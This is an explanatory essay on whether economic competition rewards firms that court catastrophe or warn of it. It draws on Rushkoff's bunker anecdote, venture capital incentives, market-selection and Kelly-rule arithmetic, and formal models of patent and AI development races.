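# Economic competition and risky technology development: whether markets reward those who court catastrophe or warn of it

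## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Companies that develop a dangerous technology mostly compete with other companies, and it is far from obvious whether competition makes them more or less careful. A chemical firm that skimps on maintenance can undersell a careful rival, but it can also have an explosion at its plant and lose its customers. The question has become more pressing with artificial intelligence (AI), because several of the people who lead its development say that it could end in catastrophe, yet they continue to compete with one another to develop it. Their companies, which include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are called frontier labs, meaning companies that develop the most capable AI models.

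One bleak answer is that competitive technology markets, especially digital ones, give most of their rewards to whoever finishes first. People who take large risks and spend little on safety therefore earn more than those who work steadily and carefully. They can use some of that money to protect themselves, so when a risk goes wrong, the harm falls mostly on others. As careful competitors fall behind, risk-takers make up more of the market. The American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff popularized a version of this argument in *Survival of the Richest*, and other writers have made similar arguments about AI.

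The claim has four links, and each can be true or false:

1. Rewards in these markets depend on a firm's position relative to its rivals, more than on how well it does in absolute terms.
2. Where rewards depend on relative position, it pays to gamble and to skimp on safety.
3. Gamblers can shield themselves from the harm that their gambles do.
4. The market therefore fills with such actors.

Any of these steps can fail. A market may reward firms by rank and still ruin those that gamble, if customers leave a firm after its first accident. Gambling may be profitable for a while and then ruin the gamblers along with everyone else. Careful firms might dominate a market where gambling is profitable and escape is easy, because a regulator keeps the gamblers out or because the founders want something besides money.

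### Two senses of "catastrophising"

The word "catastrophising" comes from psychology. Grammarphobia's *whadda catastastroke* (2008), a column on English usage, dates the verb's first published use to a 1962 book by the psychologist Albert Ellis, who used it for people who tell themselves that an unfortunate situation is unbearable. Dictionary.com's entry for *catastrophize* defines the everyday sense as viewing or talking about something as worse than it is.

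Applied to technology companies, the word can mean two things. A company courts catastrophe when it acts in ways that risk one, such as releasing a powerful model before finishing its tests. It warns of catastrophe when it talks about the risk, as when an executive tells a parliamentary committee that AI might escape human control. The dictionary meaning is closer to warning, but it also implies exaggeration, which is not meant here. A warning can be both profitable and accurate, so evidence that it made money doesn't show whether it was true.

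A company can court catastrophe, warn of it, or do both. Whether markets reward each is a separate question, so proof that warnings are profitable would not show that recklessness is. The evidence on recklessness lies in firms' conduct and its consequences: how long they test, what they spend, how often accidents follow and who ends up paying. The evidence on warnings lies in who gives them, what laws those speakers ask for, and whether investors, customers or legislators then respond in ways that profit the speakers.

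Recklessness is also hard to see because it usually does no harm. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures it per month. A driver who reads messages at the wheel and runs a 1 per cent hazard of a serious crash each month has a 45 per cent chance of crashing within five years. The same driver has an 89 per cent chance of getting through one year without a crash, so a clean record over one year is weak evidence of careful driving.

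### Prizes, ranks and gambles

In zero-sum competition one party's gain equals the others' loss. When friends play poker for money, for example, whatever one of them wins, the rest have lost. Ordinary trade is positive-sum. If someone sells an unused bicycle to a neighbour who needs one, both are better off. Business rivalry usually mixes the two. Market shares are zero-sum because they must add up to 100 per cent, but every firm's sales can rise at once if the market grows.

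In a winner-take-all contest, finishing first brings most or all of the reward, so relative position matters more than absolute performance. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook, in *Winner-Take-All Society*, contrast this with piecework, where a worker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1 per cent more than a colleague who assembles 100. In a winner-take-all market, a difference that small can decide who earns a fortune and who earns very little. In *How Winner-Take-All Markets Arise*, Frank and Cook quote a commercial about the Olympics: "You don't win the silver medal, you lose the gold." They also note that such contests invite waste, because rivals spend heavily to gain an edge over one another and the spending cancels out. Ordinary workplaces sometimes pay by rank too, and Lazear and Rosen (1979) argued in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* that this suits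 an employer well under some conditions.

"Zero-sum" and "winner-take-all" mean different things but are easily confused. Rushkoff, in *How to be “Team Human” in the Digital Future*, uses both in describing a "zero-sum winner-takes-all competition" over the future. Cutting a cake into equal slices is zero-sum but has no winner. A race to build advanced AI might be winner-take-all in its profits without being zero-sum, because a catastrophe would hurt the leading firm as well as the last.

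A high-variance strategy is a choice with widely spread outcomes, some very good and some very bad, whatever its average. Suppose a baker can enter a village contest with a familiar cake that always scores 7 out of 10, or with an ambitious one that scores 9 a third of the time and 4 otherwise. The ambitious cake averages about 5.7, so if the village paid by the point, the familiar cake would be the better choice. If there is a single prize and the best rival cake scores 8, the familiar cake never wins and the ambitious one wins a third of the time. If the best rival scores only 6, the familiar cake always wins. A single prize therefore gives competitors who expect to lose by playing safe a reason to gamble, and gives a clear leader a reason to be cautious.

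The contest also shows how studying only successful companies can mislead. Suppose ninety bakers enter with the familiar cake and ten gamble on the ambitious one. One of the gamblers wins about 98 times in 100, yet on average two thirds of the gamblers finish below every careful baker. Someone who interviewed only winners would never meet those failed gamblers.

Gambling and skimping on safety are separate, although the claim joins them. A firm that stakes everything on an unproven battery design risks its investors' money, but if it also skips the fire tests, it risks its customers' houses. Evidence that competition encourages bold designs does not by itself show that it encourages firms to skip tests.

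### Who bears the loss

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), an explainer from the International Monetary Fund, uses the traditional example of pollution. A factory owner counts the direct costs of production but not the harm that smoke does to the family living nearby. Since the owner's private cost is lower than the cost to society, the factory produces too much. Externalities can also be beneficial. A company's research adds to general knowledge that others use without paying for it, so companies have too little reason to do research. Safety research is plausibly an example, since a lab that publishes a method for detecting dangerous models helps rivals who contributed nothing.

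A hedge reduces a decision-maker's own loss if a bad event happens, without making the event less likely, as prevention does. Fire insurance is a hedge against a house fire, while replacing old wiring helps prevent one. A private bunker is also a hedge. Limited liability is in effect a hedge too, because this legal rule means a company's owners can lose no more than they put in, however much harm the company causes.

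A little arithmetic shows how hedges and externalities work together. Let a gamble bring its owner a gain *G* if it goes well, and let it cause a total harm *H* with probability *p*. If the owner bears a share *s* of that harm, the gamble is worth taking for the owner when

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,s\,H$$

Suppose a gamble yields $100 million if it succeeds but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does $2 billion of harm. The expected gain is $90 million and the expected harm is $200 million, so the gamble is bad for society if nobody else benefits. An owner who would bear half the harm expects to lose $100 million from a disaster, which is more than the expected gain, and declines the gamble. If the owner hedges that share down to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the owner goes ahead. Prevention would have lowered *p*, whereas the hedge lowers *s* and in this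 case makes disaster more likely, because the owner would not have taken the gamble without it. Economists call the general problem moral hazard, meaning that people decide differently when the consequences fall on somebody else.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. When everyone at a concert stands, nobody sees better than if everyone sat, but a person who sits down alone sees only backs. Everyone standing is therefore an equilibrium, though an uncomfortable one. It tends to develop row by row, as people stand because those in front have stood. In a race to the bottom, each competitor similarly lowers its standards because others do or might. Anthropic uses "race to the top" for the opposite process, in which one firm's good practice pushes rivals to match it.

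A market can fill with reckless firms when careful firms become reckless in response to their competitors. It can also happen without any firm changing its behavior, if the careful firms fail or cannot raise money.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is money, staff, computing power or time used to lower the chance or size of harm from a technology. Insurance, lawyers and public relations do not count because they are hedges that protect the company.

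Much of the safety work at an AI company is testing. Staff and outsiders attack a model to find out how it can misbehave, which is called red-teaming. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe rewards for people who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and an automated system the company built to search for them. Safety work also includes training. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, measures safety investment by the number of data points a firm collects to train a model not to give toxic replies, unqualified advice or help with misconduct.

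*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes changes that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The company stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it hardened its research systems and staged attacks on them. It also introduced monitoring that increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by about 20 per cent.

That last expense competes with other uses. Gan divides a frontier lab's compute (its stock of computing power) among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. A chip used for safety research is unavailable for the other two. Delay can also add to the danger. In Gan's model, some danger accrues with each month spent at a given level of capability, and some with each increase in capability. Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up, which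 reduces both kinds of danger, but it also means more months of exposure at each level.

Staff are harder to count than chips, because one researcher may work on several things in a week. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for tracking how much AI research is done by AI, including headcount, how researchers spend their time and how compute is distributed. Company accounts are little help here. When the research group Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it could separate research compute, compute for answering users, staff and a remainder, but it had no separate category for safety.

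Some work makes a model both safer and more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a plan for public disclosure of how labs use their chips, Dean and Larsen (2026) would class all such work as capability research, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. A lab that drew up its own figures could easily count some of this work as safety research.

Percentages of compute also depend on which total is used. In a sample disclosure that Dean and Larsen invented to show the format, research with little effect on capability takes 4 per cent of all compute and capability research takes 64 per cent. That 4 per cent of all compute is about 6 per cent of research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the company's estimate for one week of 2026 as a share of research and development compute, which excludes the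 chips that serve customers.

The kind of harm matters as much as the amount of spending. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. A company may have strong commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting people, but much weaker ones to guard against a disaster that no customer has seen.

### Four views and five disputed points

Rushkoff and others who share the bleak view hold that digital markets in particular favour gamblers who can escape the damage. A broader view is that any race squeezes out safety, whoever runs it and whether or not they can escape the damage. Researchers have explored this possibility in formal models of AI races, and Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that some industry insiders doubt the race and the push for safety can be reconciled. Defenders of competition reply that it rewards care, since buyers,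 insurers and courts punish dangerous firms, and that many gambles benefit the rest of society. A final view is that warning of catastrophe is itself good business. Stokel-Walker (2026) raises this suspicion in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* about large American labs that warn of danger while cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge.

Much of the disagreement is over five factual questions. The first is how much the winner takes in AI, and whether close followers can also make good profits. The second is whether people and firms take more risks when they compete. The third is whether competition has cut safety work at AI companies or only given them a motive to cut it. The fourth is how far law, wealth or distance shields risk-takers from the harm they cause. The fifth is whether AI companies would slow down if their rivals did. The prospects of pacing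 depend on this last question. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

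## The case that digital markets favour gamblers who can escape the damage

### The meeting and the argument Rushkoff drew from it

In 2017 Douglas Rushkoff, who teaches at the City University of New York, travelled to a private resort to give a speech on the future of technology for about half his yearly salary as a professor. He expected about a hundred investment bankers. Instead, he recounts in his 2018 essay *Survival of the Richest*, five very rich men from the hedge fund world sat down at his table and questioned him. They began with cryptocurrencies and moved on to whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from the climate crisis. Then the head of a brokerage house, who had almost finished building a bunker, asked how to keep control of his guards after "the event", the group's name for whatever disaster brings society down.

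That question took up the rest of the hour. The men considered locking up the food supply so that only they could open it, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and replacing the guards with robots. Rushkoff suggested that they treat the guards like family now and run the rest of their businesses in the same spirit, which he said would make the event less likely. The men were amused by this suggestion but not persuaded.

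Rushkoff concluded that such people see success as a way of getting away from everyone else, an outlook he calls "The Mindset". In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, an extract from the book that grew out of the essay, Rushkoff (2022) compares them to someone trying to build a car that can outrun its own exhaust. They are trying to work out how much money they must earn to protect themselves from the damage they do by earning it, which he calls the "insulation equation".

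Rushkoff's plainest example, in the interview *Douglas Rushkoff on the Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires* (Hendrix, 2022), is Epson's printers, which he had just read about in an article by the writer Cory Doctorow. By his account, the printers count the pages they print and stop working for good after a set number, supposedly because a sponge inside might fill up and leak ink, so the owner has to throw the machine out. Rushkoff imagines the manager behind that decision, who surely knows about climate change and that the waste makes it worse. The manager goes ahead anyway, Rushkoff says, because the profit gives a competitive advantage in outrunning the disaster.

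Investors make this worse by demanding growth and a quick exit. In *Douglas Rushkoff ’83 Explains the Post-Apocalyptic Plans of the Rich*, Chao (2022) reports Rushkoff's view that after the dot-com crash, investors came to see new technologies purely as a way to make fast money, provided they got out in time. Digital businesses suited them because a website can keep growing past the point where a factory would run short of workers and materials. Rushkoff (2022), in *Catastrophe is Just the Figure*, adds that investors and the young developers they fund think only about a huge hit and a lucrative "exit strategy", and treat the people their products harm, such as children who mine rare earth metals, as externalities.

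Rushkoff describes this as a loop. As ignored harms grow, the rich become keener to withdraw, which leads to more desperate business plans and more harm. People ruthless enough to adopt The Mindset gain money and control over others. Rushkoff calls the men he met "catastrophising billionaires" and the presumptive winners of the digital economy. They were making private plans for a catastrophe rather than warning the public about it, and in Rushkoff's view they were also courting one.

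### What he reported and what he inferred

The reporting consists of one conversation with five unnamed men. Rushkoff's two accounts agree on the main events and differ in small ways. In 2018 he described the men as coming from hedge funds, while in 2022 he placed them in "the tech investing and hedge-fund world" and added that one had a dozen Navy Seals on call. Such differences are normal in a retold story, but nobody else has published an account to check his against. The men had also sought out a writer to discuss survival, so they are a poor sample of rich investors, let alone of people who run technology companies.

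The claim that these men knew they were causing the disaster is an inference. In a talk reproduced in the Next Big Idea Club's *How the Mega-Rich Plan to Outsmart Doomsday*, Rushkoff says that they "genuinely understand" the devastation their business activities create. On his web page for the book, he has the men ask how to escape troubles that their own ventures helped to cause. But none of the questions he quotes in 2018 or 2022 mentions their own businesses. The disasters he lists under "the event" include a solar storm, which a hedge fund cannot cause. In the 2018 essay he also writes that the men don't believe they can affect the future. Someone who thinks disaster is coming whatever they do has a reason to buy a bunker, so the purchase is not evidence that they run their business recklessly.

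A review of the book in The Conversation makes the related complaint that Rushkoff doesn't really know what motivates the technology billionaires he writes about, because he interviewed none of them. The reviewer also finds Rushkoff's term "The Mindset" frustratingly vague, since it sometimes means libertarianism and sometimes growth-based capitalism, colonialism or narcissism. This makes the argument hard to test, because a term that broad fits almost any rich person's behaviour.

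The printer is a weak example for a different reason. One model of printer adds so little to climate change that its manager bears almost none of the resulting harm, with or without a bunker, so ordinary externalities are enough to explain the decision. Escape matters more when a gamble could also do great harm to the gambler. Rushkoff thinks bunkers would very probably fail, but someone who wrongly trusts a bunker will take the same risks as someone whose bunker is sound.

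### How profit selects firms

The argument still needs an economic mechanism, because the existence of a few people with bad motives doesn't show that a market rewards them. Rushkoff (2022) doesn't blame the market alone either, writing in *Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires* that the drive to rise above other people is as much a cause of runaway digital capitalism as a result of it.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) described a mechanism that would work whatever anyone's motives were. Businesses can't know which of several possible outcomes a choice will have, so they can't simply pick the choice that will earn the most. Firms that happen to make a profit survive, and firms that make losses disappear. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon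 only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an onlooker might call them wise even though they chose it by chance.

Firms succeed by doing better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Alchian added that as uncertainty grows, profits become more likely to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts. Other firms, lacking a better guide, then copy whatever successful companies seem to have in common, which can spread the winners' habits. He noticed that people call a rule-breaker an innovator if the venture succeeds and reckless if it fails.

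Alchian argued about what could happen and had no data on how often gamblers win. A hypothetical market shows what his mechanism implies. Suppose 2,000 firms start at size 1. Half are careful and grow by 10 per cent a round. The other half stake everything each round, with a 0.3 probability of tripling in size and a 0.7 probability of failing for good. The gamble is a bad bet on average, because a firm of size 1 has an expected size of 0.9 after one round.

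| Rounds played | Gamblers left, on average | Size of each surviving gambler | All gamblers together, on average | Size of each careful firm | All careful firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 | 900 | 1.10 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 810 | 1.21 | 1,210 |
| 4 | 8 | 81 | 656 | 1.46 | 1,464 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 729 | 531 | 1.77 | 1,772 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 59,049 | 349 | 2.59 | 2,594 |

After four rounds about eight gamblers are left, and each is some 55 times as big as a careful firm. They take all the top places in any ranking by size, so profiles of the leading companies would mislead in the same way as interviews with only the winning bakers. The gamblers as a group hold about 656, against 1,464 for the careful firms. After ten rounds there is only about a 0.6 per cent chance that even one gambler remains. (The 349 in the last row averages that small chance of a gigantic firm with the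 far likelier result of nothing.)

Selection therefore favours gamblers at first but eventually eliminates them, unless investors keep funding new ones or the gamblers stop in time. If 1,000 new gamblers enter every round, about a dozen firms of size 81 or more eventually exist at any time, although they are rarely the same firms for long. A lucky gambler who reaches 81 after four rounds and then turns careful grows to about 143 by the tenth, while a firm that was careful throughout reaches 2.6. Rushkoff treats getting out in time as part of the investors' outlook.

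Long survival doesn't prove good judgement either. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. One can therefore infer little about a company's skill from its age or size without knowing how many companies started and what risks they took.

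### What survives in the long run

The gamble in the 2,000-firm market is bad on average, but a gamble that is good on average can also ruin a firm. If success made a firm four times as large instead of three, the gamble would turn 1 into 1.2 on average, compared with the careful firm's 1.1. A firm that staked everything each round would still have only about six chances in a million of lasting ten rounds. An investor who spread money over a thousand such firms, and spread it again every round, would earn about 20 per cent a round, even though almost every firm would be ruined.

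The Kelly rule, which goes back to a 1956 paper by John Kelly, tells a gambler how much to stake. It maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth, which means maximizing the average logarithm of what the gambler has after each bet. If a firm stakes a fraction *f* of its capital on the improved gamble and runs the rest carefully, its growth rate is

$$g(f) = 0.3\,\ln\big(1.1(1-f) + 4f\big) + 0.7\,\ln\big(1.1(1-f)\big)$$

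The best stake is about 3.4 per cent of the firm's capital, which raises growth from 10 per cent a round to just under 10.2 per cent. If the firm stakes everything, the second logarithm falls to minus infinity, which no prize can offset. The best stake in the original gamble is zero.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, survey what economists have proved about markets that select in this way. In one of their own models, a single investor whose rule gives the highest expected growth in wealth share eventually owns everything, and that rule need not be the one with the highest expected return. They also describe Dutta and Radner's work on firms that maximize expected profit for their owners. These firms pay out everything above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt any of them. Different rules give the best chance of survival. These results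 go against the idea that markets reward gambling in general.

Other results suggest that gamblers can survive in some markets. In a complete market, where people can trade a claim on every possible future state of the world, equally patient investors with accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth, and a taste for risk neither helps nor hurts survival. This can fail in incomplete markets, where over-optimistic investors may push prices so high that better-informed ones choose to save less and spend more, which shrinks their share of the wealth. Blume and Easley also point out that investors with mistaken expectations may finance firms that don't maximize profits, and the fate of those firms then depends on that of their backers. The market for private startups is far from complete, since a sceptic has almost no way to bet against one.

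None of these models includes harm to bystanders, and adding it makes the long run much less reassuring. Selection removes reckless firms only after they have gambled, which may be too late for the careful ones. If each gamble in the example of 2,000 firms also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying every firm, careful or not, the original gamblers would have a 13 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, because they make about 1,400 gambles in total before they die out. If investors funded 1,000 new gamblers every round, the chance of a disaster within ten rounds would be about 75 per cent.

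### The investors who keep paying for gambles

Venture capital funds invest in young companies, called startups, and profit by selling their stakes when another company buys the startup or when it lists on the stock market, which is called an exit. A few investments bring in most of the money. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, the law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023) cite figures from one large investor in venture funds, for whom about 6 per cent of investments produced about 60 per cent of returns. The most successful funds in those data also had more loss-making investments than other funds.

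*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, an earlier study by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), found a similar pattern. It treats startups as experiments whose results nobody can predict. According to Thought Economics' summary of the same title, about 55 per cent of startups that raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009 closed at a loss, while about 6 per cent returned more than five times the investment and made over half of the gross returns. The study's best-known example is Google, in which the venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in 1999. By 2005, Kerr and colleagues report, the stake had returned 320 times its cost.

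Recent exits are even more concentrated in a few companies. The sale of the cybersecurity company Wiz and the merger of Elon Musk's AI company xAI with his rocket company SpaceX made up 81.2 per cent of the value of all US venture exits in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report by a data firm and the investors' trade association. SpaceX then went public at a value of $1.7 trillion, 17 times that of the next-largest venture-backed American technology listing, according to GamesBeat's *SpaceX drives VC exits and IPO value to all-time record* (2026). These figures measure deal size, not investors' gains, but they help explain why a fund would rather own one huge company than ten respectable ones. AI's share of US venture investment has risen from 10 per cent to 65 per cent in a decade (NVCA, 2026).

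Broughman and Wansley argue that these returns lead investors to push founders into gambles they would rather avoid. A fund with twenty companies triples its money if nineteen fail and one returns sixty times its cost. Fund managers typically take 20 per cent of the profits and share none of the losses, but founders have most of their wealth in a single company. In one of the paper's examples, a founder's expected payoff is $40 million from a risky strategy and $23 million from a safe one, before the first investor takes a share. The founder still prefers the safe strategy, because the risky one has a 50 per cent chance of paying nothing.

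Investors can change the founder's mind by taking over some of the risk. They might buy $2 million of the founder's shares before anyone knows how the company will turn out. In the paper's example, this leaves the founder's expected payout at $30 million but cuts the cost of bearing the risk from $17.25 million to $14.79 million. Investors can also let a struggling founder keep the job, or find the founder another one if the company fails. These ordinary hedges directly affect how people run companies.

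Some of the danger then falls on other people. Broughman and Wansley note that harm may appear only after the investors have sold, or may exceed what the company can pay. They describe founders who hire without checking references, launch unfinished products and put off legal compliance to grow faster. Zenefits, an insurance startup, knowingly let unlicensed staff sell policies. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX lost billions of dollars of its customers' money, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later admitted that he had spent no time or effort on managing risk. Sequoia had invested in FTX without taking a seat on its board.

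The costs can also fall on a company's own staff. In 2015 the directors of Good Technology, which made security software for phones, turned down an offer of $825 million because they hoped a stock market listing would bring more. Within months the company sold for $425 million. The venture investors had first claim on the proceeds, so ordinary shareholders, including employees, received only $40 million. They sued and won a settlement of $52 million, so in this case the law made the gamblers' side pay something.

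Broughman and Wansley have no access to what investors tell founders in private, so they rely on investors' public advice and on patterns in how startups behave. This evidence shows that the pressure is plausible, but it doesn't measure how common it is. Digital businesses seem especially exposed to it because adding a user to a software product costs almost nothing, so a winner can grow very quickly. Cloud computing, which lets a startup rent computers instead of buying them, has also made new software companies much cheaper to launch, and some economists think this led funds to place smaller bets on more of them. For the 2,000 firms, these two changes mean bigger prizes and more gamblers.

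Markets may also weed out bad gambles later than they used to. In *Cancer Capital*, the technology writer and entrepreneur Dash (2026) points to Project Prometheus, an AI startup linked to Jeff Bezos that raised $6.2 billion in its first round and another $12 billion seven months later. Dash says it had no products or customers. An early investor can record a large gain when the next investor pays a higher price, long before any customer has judged the company. Kerr and colleagues observed earlier that a few investors often decide a startup's fate before its idea can compete in a market. The gain remains on paper until someone buys the stake, but the money invested keeps new gambles going in the meantime.

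### Large firms that took a different path

The industry's history is a strong objection to this argument, and some of the best evidence comes from Dash. Microsoft first raised venture capital in 1981, six years after it began, and took only $1 million. By then it had $17 million a year in revenue and had made the deal with IBM that established its dominance. Apple took about half a million dollars in January 1978, when it had shipped two products and was profitable. Both became giants without first having investors who needed them to grow enormously or fail. Dash accepts that both companies have done harm since, but their success didn't depend on early recklessness.

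Google is a different kind of counterexample. Its backers took a gamble, because in 1999 nobody could know that its search engine would win. If it had failed, they would have lost their money, but the public would have lost very little. Most startups are like this, so skewed venture returns are weak evidence of physical danger. Even the investor Reid Hoffman, who advises startups to launch products that embarrass them and to leave some problems unsolved while they grow, acknowledges that synthetic biology needs tighter control of risk. The pressure for speed that leads a social network to release a clumsy first version could lead a company working with dangerous organisms or very capable AI to skip a test that protects other people.

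## The case that a race squeezes out safety whoever runs it

Rushkoff's argument depends on people who risk disaster because they expect to escape it. A broader argument applies even if everyone who develops a dangerous technology means well and would suffer in a disaster along with everybody else. If most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, and safety work takes time, each developer still has a reason to do slightly less of it than its rivals. Replacing the people in charge would then change little, because their successors would face the same incentive.

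The worry is older than AI. The economist Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that some physicists on the American atomic bomb project feared an explosion might set off a chain reaction and end life on earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take any chance of that. He still let the work continue after calculations put the chance slightly below three in a million, the limit he had chosen. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", since the real doubt was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb later released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated. Compton would have died with everyone else if the atmosphere had ignited, yet he accepted some risk of that while Germany might have been building the same weapon.

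### Patent races

Economists first modelled races of this sort with patents as the prize. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined identical firms that each spend money on research. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely, but the exact date is random, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. With more rivals, each firm spends less because it is less likely to win, yet the first discovery comes sooner because more firms are trying. Each firm also spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because part of what it gains is its rivals' loss.

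Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society. They added that the research may be too fast but involve too little risk-taking. A race can therefore speed firms up without making them take more risks, which is another reason to distinguish gambling from skimping on safety.

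Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that no firm in these early models can ever pull ahead, because past research has no effect on the present chance of a discovery. Where firms can build up a lead, a follower may give up even if its chances are almost as good as the leader's, unless it can jump ahead. If its rivals give up, the leader has time to be careful.

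### How much safety a lead can buy

Patent races waste money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a race that can also end in disaster. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a numerical capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works equals the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

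A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. A disaster leaves every team with 0. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The leader picks a safety level *s*. The second team can stand aside, in which case the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the second team expects *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is enough to overtake the leader, and expect about *s* − *D*. Overtaking pays when

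$$s - D > s(1-e), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader can keep a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would overtake, because its expected payoff would be 0.4 from overtaking and 0.3 from standing aside. At 0.4, both choices have an expected payoff of 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the limit falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the same lead allows complete safety.

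The leader wins in all three cases and would prefer to be safer, but competition from the team behind prevents this. That team would also lose everything in a disaster.

A team's knowledge and the number of its rivals matter too. Armstrong and colleagues assume that chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, which they call μ. When μ is large, talent counts for much more than skimping. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

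| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams add to the danger because they give each team more reason to cut safety. When no team has any information, a small cut improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five, so the expected harm from its cut shrinks as more teams join.

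There is an exception to this when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3 per cent with two.

The finding that knowledge is dangerous also has exceptions. If talent matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when every team knows all the capabilities than when each knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that states may learn they are far apart, which lets the leader relax, or that they are close, which intensifies the race. The formula *D*/*e* also shows this, because a leader that discovers a large *D* can take more precautions.

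### Splitting the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves part of the pool from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

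If one firm owned all the chips in the industry, moving a chip from safety to speed would get it AGI a little earlier, but it would have no rivals to beat. If five firms each owned a fifth, a firm that moved a chip to speed would also take some chance of winning from the other four, and it would count this as a gain. All five firms would reason the same way, so none would get ahead, but fewer chips would be left for safety.

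Adding firms doesn't always make a race worse. In Polborn's earlier model, players compete with a technology that is stronger when they put fewer restrictions on it, and removing restrictions requires no resources. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained player. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one weakens its own position without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction. The levels that can last depend only on the preferences of the player that most wants to win. When a small advantage is very likely to decide the contest, everyone drops all restrictions, even if winning is worth very little compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

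This is perhaps the bleakest result for anyone who hopes that responsible companies will set the standard, since a single eager rival can decide the outcome for all of them. Polborn notes, however, that if winning is worth fairly little, two competitors are the worst case in this model and adding more reduces the recklessness. With more competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, so a player gains less by loosening its restrictions. In the formula for the most reckless player, a third competitor reduces the recklessness if that player fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win, and increases it otherwise.

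The two models differ mainly in how an extra firm affects the others. In the 2026 model, it reduces each firm's share of the pool, while in the earlier model firms don't have to share anything. An AI company that enters the market with new money and new chips doesn't fit either model exactly.

### Racing towards something not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain by achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race.

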